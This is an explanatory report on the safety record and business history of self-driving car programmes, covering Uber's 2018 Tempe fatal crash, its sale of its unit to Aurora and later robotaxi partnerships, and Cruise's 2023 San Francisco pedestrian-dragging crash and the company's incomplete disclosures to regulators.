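Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations filled that role without experience in safety management. The unit had a drug-testing policy but did not test Vasquez before or after the crash. IEEE Spectrum reported that, instead of a safety plan, staff had company values such as "We have a bias for action and accountability".

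Arizona's controls were just as loose. Companies did not have to apply to the state to test cars with a safety driver aboard. The governor had set up an oversight committee in 2015, but it met only twice and collected no safety information from the companies.

Before the crash, Uber's cars had driven the Tempe loop about 50,000 times, or 560,000 miles if every run covered the whole loop. These runs show that the software and a safety driver together could cope with ordinary traffic on those streets, but not that the software could cope alone, because safety drivers were there to correct its mistakes and the number of runs doesn't indicate how often they did. The distance is also too short to tell much about the risk of deaths, since average human drivers would be expected to go about 180 times as far between deaths.

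The runs were also more repetitive than the total suggests. Engineers learn far less from the 50,000th lap of a route than from the first few hundred, while safety drivers grow more confident that nothing will happen. The situation the software failed to handle was not especially rare. Safety drivers told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber had trained them for it on a closed course with motorised dummies, but it had not prepared its software for jaywalkers.

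### Who was to blame

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It also found that Uber contributed to the crash by assessing risk inadequately, overseeing its safety drivers ineffectively, and lacking adequate measures against automation complacency. It attributed all three failings to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight.

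The board voted 3–0 for this finding, but its members criticized Uber more harshly than the wording suggests. Chairman Robert Sumwalt called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions", according to Insurance Journal. IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019) quotes him calling the actions of both the system and the driver "symptoms of a deeper problem". Vice-chairman Bruce Landsberg wrote that the crash was predictable and avoidable.

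Marc Green, a human-factors expert, thinks the NTSB's finding of probable cause contradicts its own analysis. The NTSB explained at length that people are bad at watching a reliable machine and that Uber had done too little about it, then named the operator, Vasquez, as the probable cause. Green's *Death By Uber 4* argues that safety agencies habitually call the last event before a crash the probable cause and treat earlier decisions as background. He holds that both Uber and Herzberg had far more time to prevent the collision than Vasquez did, and he doubts that every normal driver watching the road would have avoided it.

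The NTSB does not formally assign blame, and the law bars its reports from evidence in civil suits for damages. Even so, Newsday's report of Vasquez's sentencing described her inattention as the main cause of the crash.

Green is right that lapses were inevitable, and a driver can hardly help her mind wandering on the 73rd lap. But Vasquez chose to stream a television show for the whole trip, and she knew the rule against phones. Still, her mistake affected one car, while Uber's decisions put 40 cars and 254 safety drivers in Tempe in the same position. With so many people doing a job that people do badly, one of them was likely to be looking away when the software failed. Only Uber could have reduced that risk, by keeping the second person in each car, watching the camera footage or making Volvo's braking work alongside its own.

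The law treated Uber and Vasquez differently. Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, which Fortune (2018) noted also spared it a court ruling on who is liable when a self-driving car kills someone. In March 2019 Yavapai County prosecutor Sheila Sullivan Polk decided that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. Her office handled the case because Maricopa County, where Tempe lies, had a potential conflict of interest, according to KQED. Polk recommended that police investigate Vasquez further, Fortune (2019) reported. Streetsblog California's *Uber Got Off the Hook for Killing a Pedestrian* (2019) argued that the decision showed technology companies they could take extreme risks with untested systems and go unpunished.

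In 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, as Shepardson reported for Reuters. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer had asked for six months without supervision, arguing that a crash was only a matter of time because Uber had put her in the car without a second employee. The prosecutor answered that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road.

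### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended Uber's permission to test there a week later. The company closed its Tempe operation in May 2018. It resumed testing in December 2018, in Pittsburgh only, on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph.

By then Uber had changed most of the rules that failed in Tempe. The software now kept an object's tracking history when the label changed, and it treated crossing mid-block as something a pedestrian might do. Uber removed the one-second suppression and let the car brake hard even when that would only make a crash less severe. It moved its radars to a different frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, and it worked with Volvo on which system's braking command should take priority. The technical problems Uber had given as reasons for switching off Volvo's system took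 at most nine months to solve.

Uber re-ran the crash in simulation with its September 2018 software. The new version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and began braking in time to avoid her. This shows the engineers had fixed this failure, but because they knew exactly which failure to fix, the simulation is little evidence of how the software would handle the next unfamiliar case.

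The company also put two people back in each car. When the person at the wheel looked away for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, began drug tests in earnest and set up a safety department separate from the engineering and testing teams. Sumwalt praised Uber's cooperation, and the NTSB concluded that the changes had begun to address the problems it had found.

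Regulators made fewer changes. The NTSB asked NHTSA to require every company testing an automated driving system to submit a safety assessment for review. Submission was voluntary at the time, and only 16 developers had submitted one, although 62 held permits to test in California. Pennsylvania, influenced by the crash, issued guidance in July 2018 asking companies that test above 25 mph to use either two people or a driver with extra training. Arizona had changed nothing by the time the NTSB finished its investigation in November 2019, so another company could still test there as Uber had.

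The NTSB's one recommendation to Uber was to finish building its safety management system, a company-wide method for finding risks and checking that the controls on them work. Uber expected that to take until 2024, but it sold its self-driving programme before then.

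## How Uber gave up its own system and became a seller of rides in other firms' cars

Uber kept its self-driving programme going for more than two and a half years after Herzberg's death, then invested $400 million in the company that took it over. Uber had started the programme to protect its whole business. Most of what a rider pays for an Uber trip goes to the driver, so a rival with driverless cars might undercut Uber everywhere. Travis Kalanick, the co-founder who ran Uber until 2017, called self-driving cars "existential" to the company, according to Axios' *Uber committed to self-driving cars, despite setbacks* (2019).

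### Hiring, buying and a lawsuit

Uber started six years after Google and tried to catch up by hiring. In early 2015 it announced a research partnership with Carnegie Mellon. Within months it had hired about 40 people from the university's robotics engineering centre, including the director. In August 2016 it bought Otto, a self-driving truck start-up less than a year old, for shares worth up to about $680 million. Otto's co-founder Anthony Levandowski had been a leading engineer on Google's car project until that January, and Uber put him in charge of all its self-driving work.

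In December 2016 Uber began offering rides in San Francisco in self-driving Volvos with safety drivers. It had not applied for California's test permit, which cost $150. Uber argued that the rules covered only cars that could drive without supervision, and that its cars still needed a person at the wheel. On the first day a camera filmed one of the cars running a red light, which Uber blamed on the safety driver. A week later the DMV revoked the registrations of all 16 cars. Uber sent them to Arizona, where the governor had invited the company and it needed no permit.

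Waymo sued Uber in February 2017, alleging that Levandowski had downloaded about 14,000 confidential files before he left Google and that Uber was using Waymo's lidar designs. Waymo had become suspicious when a supplier accidentally copied it on an email with a drawing of an Uber circuit board that looked much like Waymo's. Levandowski refused to testify, and Uber fired him that May.

The trial opened on 5 February 2018, and the companies settled four days later. Uber gave Waymo 0.34% of its shares, worth $244.8 million at the valuation Fortune (2018) used. IndustryWeek put the value at $184 million, based on the lower price SoftBank had just paid for Uber shares. Waymo originally wanted $1.86 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Uber and Waymo trade theft battle ends in surprise $245M settlement* (2018).

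Uber also agreed to keep Waymo's confidential information out of its hardware and software. Dara Khosrowshahi, who had replaced Kalanick as chief executive, said he did not believe any trade secrets had reached Uber but conceded that the company should have handled the Otto purchase differently. Levandowski pleaded guilty in 2020 to stealing a trade secret. A judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, and President Trump pardoned him before he served any of it.

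The settlement continued to affect Uber's engineering. In November 2019 Uber disclosed that an independent expert had found problems in its self-driving software, and that it might have to pay Waymo for a licence or redesign parts of the system as a result.

### What the programme cost

Uber listed on the stock market in May 2019. In its filing for the listing, it disclosed three years of research spending, which Carrier Management (2019) reported, and it disclosed the unit's losses in later results. The table's figures all include smaller projects such as flying taxis.

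| Year | $ million | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 230 | Research and development spending |
| 2017 | 384 | Research and development spending |
| 2018 | 457 | Research and development spending |
| 2019 | 499 | Adjusted loss |
| 2020 | 375 | Adjusted loss |

Uber's adjusted losses over the five years add up to about $1.9 billion. The true cost was somewhat higher, because adjusted losses leave out items such as staff pay in shares. Cruise was a bigger spender. It spent $728 million in 2018 and expected to spend more than $1 billion in 2019.

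A week after Uber filed to go public, Toyota, the car-parts maker Denso and SoftBank's Vision Fund agreed to invest $1 billion in its self-driving unit. The deal valued the unit at $7.25 billion and made it a separate company with its own board. Toyota also agreed to contribute up to $300 million to development over three years, and Uber later reported $25 million a quarter in revenue from this contribution.

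### The sale to Aurora

On 7 December 2020 Uber agreed to transfer its self-driving unit to Aurora, a developer co-founded by Chris Urmson, the former head of Google's project. Under the terms in Uber's *Form 8-K* (2020), a notice to the US securities regulator, Uber would invest $400 million in cash and end up with about 26% of Aurora. Uber, the unit's other investors and the employees who moved to Aurora would together hold about 40%. The two companies would work together to put self-driving cars on Uber's network. The sale closed in January 2021.

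The deal valued Aurora at $10 billion, according to unnamed people quoted in *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora* (Chapman and Hull, 2020). At that price the 40% was worth $4 billion. Subtracting Uber's cash leaves about $3.6 billion for the unit, half of what Toyota, Denso and SoftBank had thought it was worth 20 months earlier.

Aurora decided to automate trucks before taxis. It went public in 2021, and in spring 2025 it began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with no driver. Uber's freight business was one of Aurora's first customers, but none of its robotaxis were carrying Uber's passengers.

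### Why Uber sold

The crash alone does not seem to explain why Uber gave up its own system. It ended Uber's Arizona tests and kept its cars off the roads for nine months, but the $1 billion investment came a year later, from companies that knew about the crash, and California gave Uber a new test permit in February 2020.

The lost time hurt because Uber was already far behind. Days after the crash, the *New York Times* reported from internal documents that Uber's cars in Arizona were struggling to average 13 miles between interventions by the safety driver. Waymo had reported about 5,600 miles for its test cars in California. Differences in how companies count interventions can't explain a gap of about 400 to one.

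Pressure to cut costs before the stock-market listing explains the 2019 investment better than it explains the sale. The investment moved some of the cost on to Toyota, Denso and SoftBank three weeks before the shares began trading. The sale came 19 months after the listing, so the explanation does not fit its date, and Uber had also told investors to expect higher spending on the technology.

The pandemic fits the timing much better. In the last quarter of 2020, Uber's ride business earned $293 million before central costs, down from $742 million a year earlier. The self-driving unit cut its quarterly loss from $130 million to $72 million over the same period, but that loss rose from 18% to 25% of the ride business's earnings. Uber also disposed of its flying-taxi and electric-bike businesses that year and invested in both buyers. In Uber's *Q4 2020 Earnings Call* (2021), management presented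 the disposals as a way to concentrate on rides and deliveries.

By selling the unit, Uber avoided years of further spending, probably at a higher rate if it wanted to keep up with Cruise and Waymo. It can't have sold to save cash in the short run, since the $400 million it paid in was more than the unit lost in all of 2020.

Uber believes it needs access to robotaxis but does not have to build them. In its 2019 listing documents, it already predicted a long period of "hybrid autonomy", with human drivers and driverless cars working side by side. The main argument for mixing the two is that demand for rides rises and falls through the week. If a city needs 1,000 cars on Saturday night and 200 on Tuesday morning, a company with only robotaxis must either buy 1,000 and leave most of them idle on Tuesday, or turn riders away on Saturday. Uber could keep 200 robotaxis busy all week and meet the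 rest of the demand with drivers who bring their own cars.

That argument works only if Uber can choose among several suppliers. A developer far ahead of its rivals can sell rides through its own app and has little reason to share the fare with Uber.

Uber probably sold its self-driving unit to Aurora because its system was too far behind to justify the cost of catching up, and the pandemic determined when it sold. The terms show that Uber still wanted access to self-driving cars, since it could have shut the unit down but instead kept a stake in Aurora and a claim on its cars.

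### How a Waymo ride through Uber works

Uber's best-known supplier is Waymo, which had sued it. Waymo cars appeared on the Uber app in Phoenix in 2023. In 2024 the two companies announced a closer arrangement for Austin and Atlanta, where riders could book Waymo cars only through Uber. Service began in Austin in March 2025 and in Atlanta that June.

A rider in Austin who orders an ordinary UberX may get a Waymo Jaguar, at the same price as a car with a driver. Uber's software chooses the car and takes the payment. Waymo's ADS drives, and Waymo sends help if the car breaks down. Between trips the car goes to a depot that Uber is responsible for.

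| Task or cost | Who bears it in Austin and Atlanta |
|---|---|
| Owning the cars | Waymo |
| Driving system, roadside help, some rider support | Waymo |
| Matching riders to cars, setting the fare | Uber |
| Cleaning, charging, repairs, depots | Uber, which uses a contractor |
| Insurance, division of the fare | Not in the companies' announcement |

Texas law treats the owner of an automated driving system as the car's operator when the car breaks a traffic rule, so responsibility for violations also falls on Waymo.

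Waymo gained riders from the first day without advertising a new app or building depots. In return it gave up part of each fare and its direct contact with passengers. Uber gained driverless cars without paying to develop them or, in these two cities, to buy them. In May 2025 Khosrowshahi said that the average Waymo in Austin completed more trips a day than 99% of Uber's drivers there. The comparison favors the robotaxi, because many drivers work only a few hours and a robotaxi can run nearly all day.

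Drivers carry some of the risk too. A union of Uber and Lyft drivers in Atlanta says Waymo's cars have lowered its members' pay (Landymore, 2026, *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay*). That is plausible, since each trip given to a robotaxi is one a driver does not get, but the number of drivers and the level of fares also affect pay. Uber makes the drivers' case when it suits the company. It opposes a Waymo-backed bill to allow robotaxis in Washington, D.C., arguing that they would displace human drivers.

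Uber's main risk was that Waymo would stop needing it, and in 2026 that began to happen. In June Waymo's cars left the Uber app in Phoenix (Popa, 2026, *Waymo and Uber quietly part ways in Phoenix*). In July Uber confirmed that Waymo would launch its own app in Austin and Atlanta in January 2028. Uber's shares fell more than 4% that day.

Waymo's existing cars will stay on Uber until at least May 2028, when the contract ends, according to TTNews' *Waymo explores options to leave Uber robotaxi deal*. Once the exclusivity ends, Uber will be free to bring Waymo's competitors into both cities. By July, Waymo had not announced another city with Uber for more than a year, and had launched in six cities on its own app.

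Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, explained the change in an interview quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Cuts Ties With Uber, Will Serve Riders Directly* (2026). She said Waymo had used partners when it lacked scale, but riders on Uber could not be sure of getting a Waymo, which she called "a little bit of a crapshoot". She also wanted Waymo to have its own relationship with riders. Uber had complained about Waymo's safety and reliability, according to *Waymo to end Uber exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta* (Popa, 2026).

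### Uber's other partners and commitments

Uber now has more than 30 partners in self-driving, and Khosrowshahi told investors in August 2026 that he did not want to depend on any one of them. Robotaxis were then available on Uber in seven cities, and he expected as many as 15 by the end of the year and 28 by the end of 2028 (Yildirim, 2026, *‘They've Had Their Fair Share of Issues’*). The table lists some of the main agreements besides Waymo's, including several from a survey by S&P Global (2026).

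| Partner | Place | Terms or stage |
|---|---|---|
| WeRide (Chinese developer) | Abu Dhabi | Driverless rides since November 2025 |
| Baidu (Chinese technology group) | Dubai | Driverless rides announced for part of the city |
| Avride (American developer) | Dallas | Opened December 2025 with a safety driver |
| Wayve (British developer) | London | Permit for supervised robotaxis, August 2026 |
| Wayve and Nissan | Tokyo | Pilot planned for late 2026 |
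| Pony.ai (Chinese developer) and Verne (Croatian operator) | Zagreb | Paid service planned |
| Volkswagen | Los Angeles first | Electric vans planned |
| Lucid (carmaker) and Nuro (developer) | San Francisco Bay Area first | At least 20,000 cars over six years, under the 2025 agreement |
| Stellantis (carmaker) and Nvidia (chip maker) | Several cities | First 5,000 vehicles |

Some of these deals expose Uber to more risk than the one with Waymo. Under the 2025 agreement with Lucid and Nuro, Uber or its fleet partners own the cars, and Uber agreed to invest $300 million in Lucid. If riders are scarce or the software is late, Uber and those partners are left with the vehicles. Uber expects to commit more than $10 billion to self-driving cars over the coming years, about five times what it spent trying to build its own. It can afford this more easily than in 2020. In the third quarter of 2026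 it generated $2.54 billion in free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, according to ABC Bourse's *Uber dépasse les attentes de Wall Street* (2026).

The fleet is still small. In November 2026 Khosrowshahi forecast about 700 fully autonomous vehicles on Uber by the end of the year and more than 2,000 by 2027. S&P Global reported in April that Uber intended to have 100,000 by 2027, but when Uber announced that figure with Nvidia in 2025, it said the expansion would start in 2027. The 700 presumably include Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta, which Uber could lose from May 2028.

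## Cruise in San Francisco and the crash of 2 October 2023

Cruise was expanding when Uber sold its self-driving unit. In late 2020 Cruise began sending test cars, converted Chevrolet Bolts, around San Francisco with nobody at the wheel. It began offering free driverless rides there in September 2021 and charging for some of them in June 2022. GM had bought Cruise in 2016 and owned about 79% of it, but largely let it run itself before the crash, according to Fortune (2024) and a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC.

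### From 30 cars at night to the whole city

In December 2022 Cruise asked the CPUC to let it charge for driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco, at any hour and at up to 35 mph. Its cars could already carry passengers for free without a safety driver across the whole city by day, but Cruise could charge for driverless rides only at night, in certain areas. Approval would mainly let Cruise earn money around the clock, which would give it a reason to run many more cars.

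The city objected. From the end of May to the end of December 2022, callers to 911 reported 92 driverless cars that had stopped where they should not have, and the city said the large majority were Cruise's. By August 2023 it had logged almost 600 incidents involving Cruise or Waymo cars in a year, and firefighters had filed 55 written reports. In its later request for a rehearing, San Francisco (2023) described cars that blocked fire stations or drove into scenes with downed power lines, and one that ran over a hose in use at a fire.

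A stalled car was also hard to clear. Most firefighters do not carry phones on emergency calls, so they had to try to reach the company's remote staff through the car's window. Cruise told the CPUC that retrieving a car took 14 minutes on average across 177 cases. The fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, testified that a fire can double in size in one minute. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, later told the *Washington Post* that critics were complaining about a 15-minute traffic delay from a service with a large public benefit.

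The CPUC also received 39 letters in favour of Cruise, including some from organisations of blind people, who stood to gain a way to travel alone.

On 10 August 2023 the commissioners voted three to one to approve Cruise's and Waymo's requests, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google's Waymo, Cruise Get Nod to Expand in San Francisco* (2023). CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) explains that Cruise's application had to meet requirements set in 2020, chiefly a plan for keeping its own passengers safe. The commissioners did not test how well the cars drove. Staff ruled that the city's protest raised policy objections that the procedure did not allow. Cruise argued that the cars' technical performance was a matter for the DMV. In a CPUC press release (2023), Commissioner John Reynolds conceded that "we do not yet have the data" to compare the cars with human drivers.

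On 17 August a Cruise car carrying a passenger entered an intersection on a green light and collided with a fire engine that was answering a call with its lights and siren on. The crash injured the passenger. Michigan Public (2023) reported that the DMV told Cruise to halve its fleet to 150 cars while the agency investigated.

Cruise's *Further update on emergency vehicle collision* (2023) explained that the car detected the siren and identified the fire engine almost as soon as it came into view. But the engine had moved into the oncoming lane to get round a red light, which made its path harder to predict, and the car braked too late. Earlier that year another Cruise car had run into the back of a city bus at about 10 mph. When Cruise recalled the software, it explained that the software had mispredicted how a bus with two hinged sections would move. In both crashes the sensors had detected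 the other vehicle, but the prediction of its path was wrong.

### The crash

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Cruise car with nobody aboard was waiting at a red light on Cyril Magnin Street, where it meets Market Street. It was in the right-hand lane, with a human-driven Nissan to its left. The light turned green and both cars pulled away. On the far side of the intersection, a woman began crossing from the right against a "Do Not Walk" signal.

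The best record of what followed is an analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired. Exponent had the car's logs and video, but it relied on what Cruise gave it, and Cruise redacted many passages before publishing the analysis. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon, built a timeline from the unredacted parts and Quinn Emanuel's report. Times in the table are measured from when the Cruise car hit the woman.

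| Seconds | Cruise car's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | The woman steps into the crosswalk, in the Cruise car's lane |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves that lane and enters the Nissan's |
| −4.7 | 15.0 | She stops in front of the Nissan, with traffic coming the other way |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −1.17 | 17.9 | She comes off the Nissan |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
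| −0.25 | 19.1 | The Cruise car's system orders braking and a slight turn to the right |
| 0 | 18.6 | The Cruise car's front bumper hits her |
| +0.23 | Slowing | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| +1.78 | 0 | It stops |
| +1.83 | 0 | It moves off again with her underneath, reaching 7.7 mph |
| +5.8 | Moving | It detects a wheel fault and begins to stop |
| +8.8 | 0 | It stops for good, about 20 feet further on |

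The woman survived with severe injuries. The Nissan's driver fled.

### Before the impact

The Cruise car's system had identified the woman as a pedestrian more than 30 seconds before the crash and tracked her as she walked to the crosswalk. When she stepped into the car's lane, a machine-learning model predicted that she would be out of the way before the car arrived, so the planner kept the car accelerating.

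That prediction was correct. By the logged speeds, the car was still about 130 feet from where it later hit her when she left its lane. Koopman objects that by not slowing, the car left itself less time to react if she came back, and that it may have broken California's rules. The state's vehicle code requires a driver approaching someone in a crosswalk to reduce speed or take any other action necessary to protect them. The car did neither, though the second option makes it debatable whether it broke the rule.

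Next, the system did not predict that the Nissan would hit her. About 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car's impact, the paths it predicted for the Nissan and the woman were consistent with a collision. But the planner compared each path only with the Cruise car's planned path. It did not check whether two other road users might hit each other, so it found nothing to avoid. Even after the Nissan hit her, in full view of the cameras, the Cruise car held its speed for about a second and then sped up slightly.

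Axios' *Driverless cars may need to drive more like humans* (2023), published four days after the crash, noted that prediction is a driverless car's hardest task. Cruise staff used phrases such as "insane hypothetical" when discussing the case internally. Although the exact path of a person thrown by a car is nearly unpredictable, the system did not need to predict it to slow down after a collision one lane away.

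The system then lost track of her as she was carried over the Nissan's bonnet and on to its roof, and within a second it recognised her only intermittently. Cruise blacked out the detailed explanation, but a tumbling body pressed against a moving car looks little like the pedestrians that such software is trained on. The software had followed a pedestrian for over half a minute, yet did not connect her with the unidentified object that appeared in front of the car. The effect was similar in the Tempe crash, where Uber's software discarded an object's tracking history whenever its label changed.

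As a fallback, the system braked when something unidentified was in the space ahead, in case it was a person. But it did not order braking until half a second after the pedestrian landed, and the car had slowed by only half a mile an hour when it hit her.

### Why the car moved off again

Cruise had programmed its cars to respond differently to different collisions. The system estimated how badly a collision might have hurt someone, based partly on what the car had hit and which side of the car had hit it. After a frontal collision with a person, the car would make an emergency stop. After a side collision, it would make an "outermost lane stop", a milder response in which it looked for a place to stop at the edge of the road.

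The system used the object's last tracked position to determine which side of the car had made contact. The woman was lying close to the bumper, where the car's body blocks the lidar's view of the ground, so the lidar detected only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The system therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. Its trouble recognising her as a pedestrian made no difference at this stage, because the collision software treated every object that was not a vehicle as a person.

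An outermost-lane stop should not have moved the car either, since it was already in that lane. But someone had mislabelled the lane's edge in the car's digital map, so the system did not accept the spot as a place to stop, and the car set off again a twentieth of a second after halting.

The car dragged her only because both errors occurred. If it had correctly recorded the impact as frontal, it would have made an emergency stop, and if its map had been correct, it should have stayed where it was. A design that needs either its software or its map to be right will fail when both are wrong, and Koopman argues that engineers must expect map errors.

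The car also had evidence that something was underneath it. Its anti-lock brakes triggered as the wheel went over her, and one of its wheels spun against her body as the car pulled forward. A camera on its left side showed her feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected her legs but did not identify or track them, and nobody had designed it to combine these signs.

The car stopped after 20 feet because one wheel was slipping against her legs and turning at a different speed from the others. The system wrongly attributed the difference to a failed wheel-speed sensor, and a failure of that kind ended the manoeuvre. The programmer Dan Luu points out in his notes on the Quinn Emanuel report that Cruise had programmed the car to travel up to 100 feet in search of a stopping place.

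Cruise had its cars move after a side impact to get them out of traffic and into a minimal risk condition. Koopman (2024) suggests in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* that the company may also have been responding to public anger about blocked lanes. This is a guess, because Cruise blacked out its design documents, but it's a reasonable one. The city had complained for months about cars that stopped and stayed where they were, and the rule made a car that could still drive leave the lane by itself.

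### Why the remote staff could not stop it

Cruise's remote assistants were contractors in Arizona who did not watch the cars continuously. After the impact, this car sent them a request for help with a three-second video clip, but Cruise had not programmed it to wait for an answer before moving.

Koopman calculates that the assistants were connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it had already been moving for about three seconds. A Cruise executive's message the next morning implies that they connected only after the car had finished moving. Even on Koopman's timing, an assistant who understood the scene at once could only have shortened the last part of the dragging.

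According to notes from Cruise's internal review, one assistant recalled seeing the woman on the car's bonnet and hearing bumps, and another saw the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not confirm either account. It learned of these assistants only after Cruise had laid off much of its staff. One then declined an interview and the other did not reply.

The assistants could have called for an ambulance, but Koopman found no sign that they or anyone else at Cruise did. A bystander called 911 about two minutes after the crash. Cruise first classified the crash as a minor collision and took two hours to raise it to the most serious category.

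### Could the car have missed her?

The Nissan hit the pedestrian, then the Cruise car hit her and dragged her. Cruise blamed the crash on a hit-and-run driver and said, when it published the reports, that its own car "unavoidably struck her". Koopman argues that the car could have avoided her or hit her more slowly, and that the dragging was preventable.

Cruise is right about the Nissan. The police found its driver most at fault, and also cited the woman for a violation. The later collisions would not have happened without the first, and Koopman does not dispute that.

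The Cruise car's collision with the pedestrian is harder to judge. Exponent calculated that the car would have avoided her completely if it had ordered full braking 0.78 seconds before impact. She landed in its lane at that moment, so a system that responded only to her landing would have had to do so with no delay. Koopman accepts that a real system needs some time to respond.

A faster response would still have reduced the impact. If the system had ordered braking 0.2 seconds after she landed, instead of about half a second after, the car would have hit her at roughly 11 mph instead of 18.6. She would still have been hurt, but probably less badly. This estimate assumes that the brakes took 0.2 seconds to act and then slowed the car at 0.7 times the acceleration due to gravity, which fits both Exponent's deadline and the half a mile an hour that the car actually lost. Cruise said after the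 crash that the car had "braked aggressively to minimize the impact", but nearly all of the hard braking came after it had hit her.

To avoid hitting the pedestrian at all, the Cruise car had to respond when the Nissan hit her, 2.9 seconds before its own impact. It was then about 77 feet from where it would hit her. Allowing half a second to respond, it could have stopped in about 33 feet, with more than 40 feet to spare. Exponent concluded that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the system had reacted to the Nissan's collision with her. The figures that Cruise left visible do not support this, though the blacked-out passages may contain a reason.

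Exponent also argued that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her. It estimated that a driver would take 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake. The total exceeds the 2.9 seconds the car took to reach her without slowing down, but that comparison is too strict because a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance. By Exponent's own deadline for braking, a driver had about 2.1 seconds to react.

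On that basis, the quickest drivers in Exponent's range would have stopped just in time, and most would have hit her, some at lower speed. A driver who had noticed a woman stranded in the next lane, with a car heading for her, would have reacted faster. Exponent puts the reaction time to an expected hazard at 1.1 to 1.6 seconds, well within the limit.

Slowing down earlier would have made quick reactions unnecessary. If the car had stayed at 13.5 mph, its speed when the woman left its lane, and everything else had happened as it did, it would have been about 43 feet from the point of impact when she landed, with roughly a second and a half to begin braking. Few human drivers would have kept to that speed on a green light once she was out of their lane, but an automated driving system gains little by speeding up while a pedestrian is still in the intersection.

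So a well-designed system could have avoided the impact, though many human drivers would not have. "Unavoidably" is fair only by the standard of an ordinary driver, and Cruise was presenting its technology as a way to reduce the crashes that such drivers cause.

Cruise's defense fails for the dragging, in which the Nissan's driver played no part. Exponent's comparison with a human driver helps to excuse the collision, but it counts against Cruise here, because Exponent found that an alert human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

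### What Koopman would change

Koopman's main recommendation is that a driverless car should not move after a collision that may have involved a person until a human has checked the scene, or at least until the system knows where everyone nearby is, including anyone under the car. On 2 October this would have caused little delay, because the remote assistants were connected within seconds. Across a fleet, it would leave more cars sitting in traffic lanes after minor bumps, which the city had complained about. A few minutes of blocked traffic is much less serious than injuring someone further, but the check must be quick because a stopped car may block an ambulance.

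He also wants systems to slow down when a nearby collision looks likely, even if they cannot predict its outcome, and to allow for people they have recently lost track of. Neither change needs better sensors, although he adds that the software had apparently not been trained on images of legs sticking out from under the car.

Cruise's leaders defended the car's record by calling the crash an "extremely rare event". The company said it was the first time one of its cars had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles. Koopman argues that serious harm on the roads is always rare per mile, so a developer has to look for rare and dangerous situations in advance and decide how the car should handle them. He could not tell whether Cruise had overlooked this situation or had considered the risk and accepted it.

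His most costly proposal is to keep safety drivers in the cars while the technology is still in development. A safety driver might well have missed the danger before the impact, but would have felt the car run over someone and could have stopped it from moving off. Most of the stalled cars that had angered the fire department would also have been easier to clear with a driver inside. But the business would not have been viable, because a robotaxi with a paid safety driver is no cheaper to run than an ordinary taxi.

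Cruise changed the software and, in November 2023, recalled 950 driving systems. By then none of its cars were carrying passengers, because California had suspended its driverless permits over the crash and what the company had told officials about it.

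## Why Cruise lost its permit and General Motors stopped paying

California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, three weeks after the crash. The agency had concluded that the cars were a danger to pedestrians and that Cruise had withheld information about the dragging.

Quinn Emanuel's report, which Cruise published in January 2024, is the fullest account of what Cruise knew and what it told officials. The law firm read more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 employees and contractors, but it was working for Cruise and GM and did not interview any regulators.

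### The day after the crash

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 October, 9:29 p.m. | The car hits the woman and drags her about 20 feet |
| 3 October, 12:53 a.m. | Cruise posts a press statement without the dragging, which its authors do not yet know about |
| 2:14 a.m. | A 45-second video from nine cameras, showing the dragging, becomes available, but no alert goes out |
| 3:45 a.m. | An engineering director posts in a chat channel with 77 members that the car seems to have moved with the woman underneath |
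| 6:00 a.m. | More than 100 people attend a crisis meeting that discusses the dragging |
| 6:45 a.m. | Senior leaders discuss it and decide not to change the press statement |
| 10:30 a.m. | Cruise meets NHTSA. The video keeps freezing, and nobody mentions the dragging |
| 11:30 a.m. | Cruise meets the DMV. Nobody mentions the dragging |
| About 12:30 p.m. | A Cruise employee phones the CPUC and does not mention it |
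| 1:40 p.m. | Cruise sends NHTSA the full video |
| 2:37 p.m. | Cruise files a written crash report with NHTSA that omits the dragging |
| 3:30 p.m. | Cruise meets San Francisco's transport agency, police and fire department. The video plays properly, officials ask about the movement, and Cruise confirms it |
| 6:05 p.m. | The crisis team holds its last meeting |

Cruise planned to play the video at every meeting and wait for questions. In a meeting to prepare for NHTSA, a deputy general counsel called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly", and the team drafted an answer in case the agency raised it. But the engineering director showed the video from his home computer, and his connection kept failing. At one point he paused the video just after the impact to take questions and never restarted it. Another Cruise lawyer on the call told a colleague afterwards that the video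 had cut out before the car moved off. Cruise therefore knew that NHTSA had missed the most important part, but it sent the file without pointing this out.

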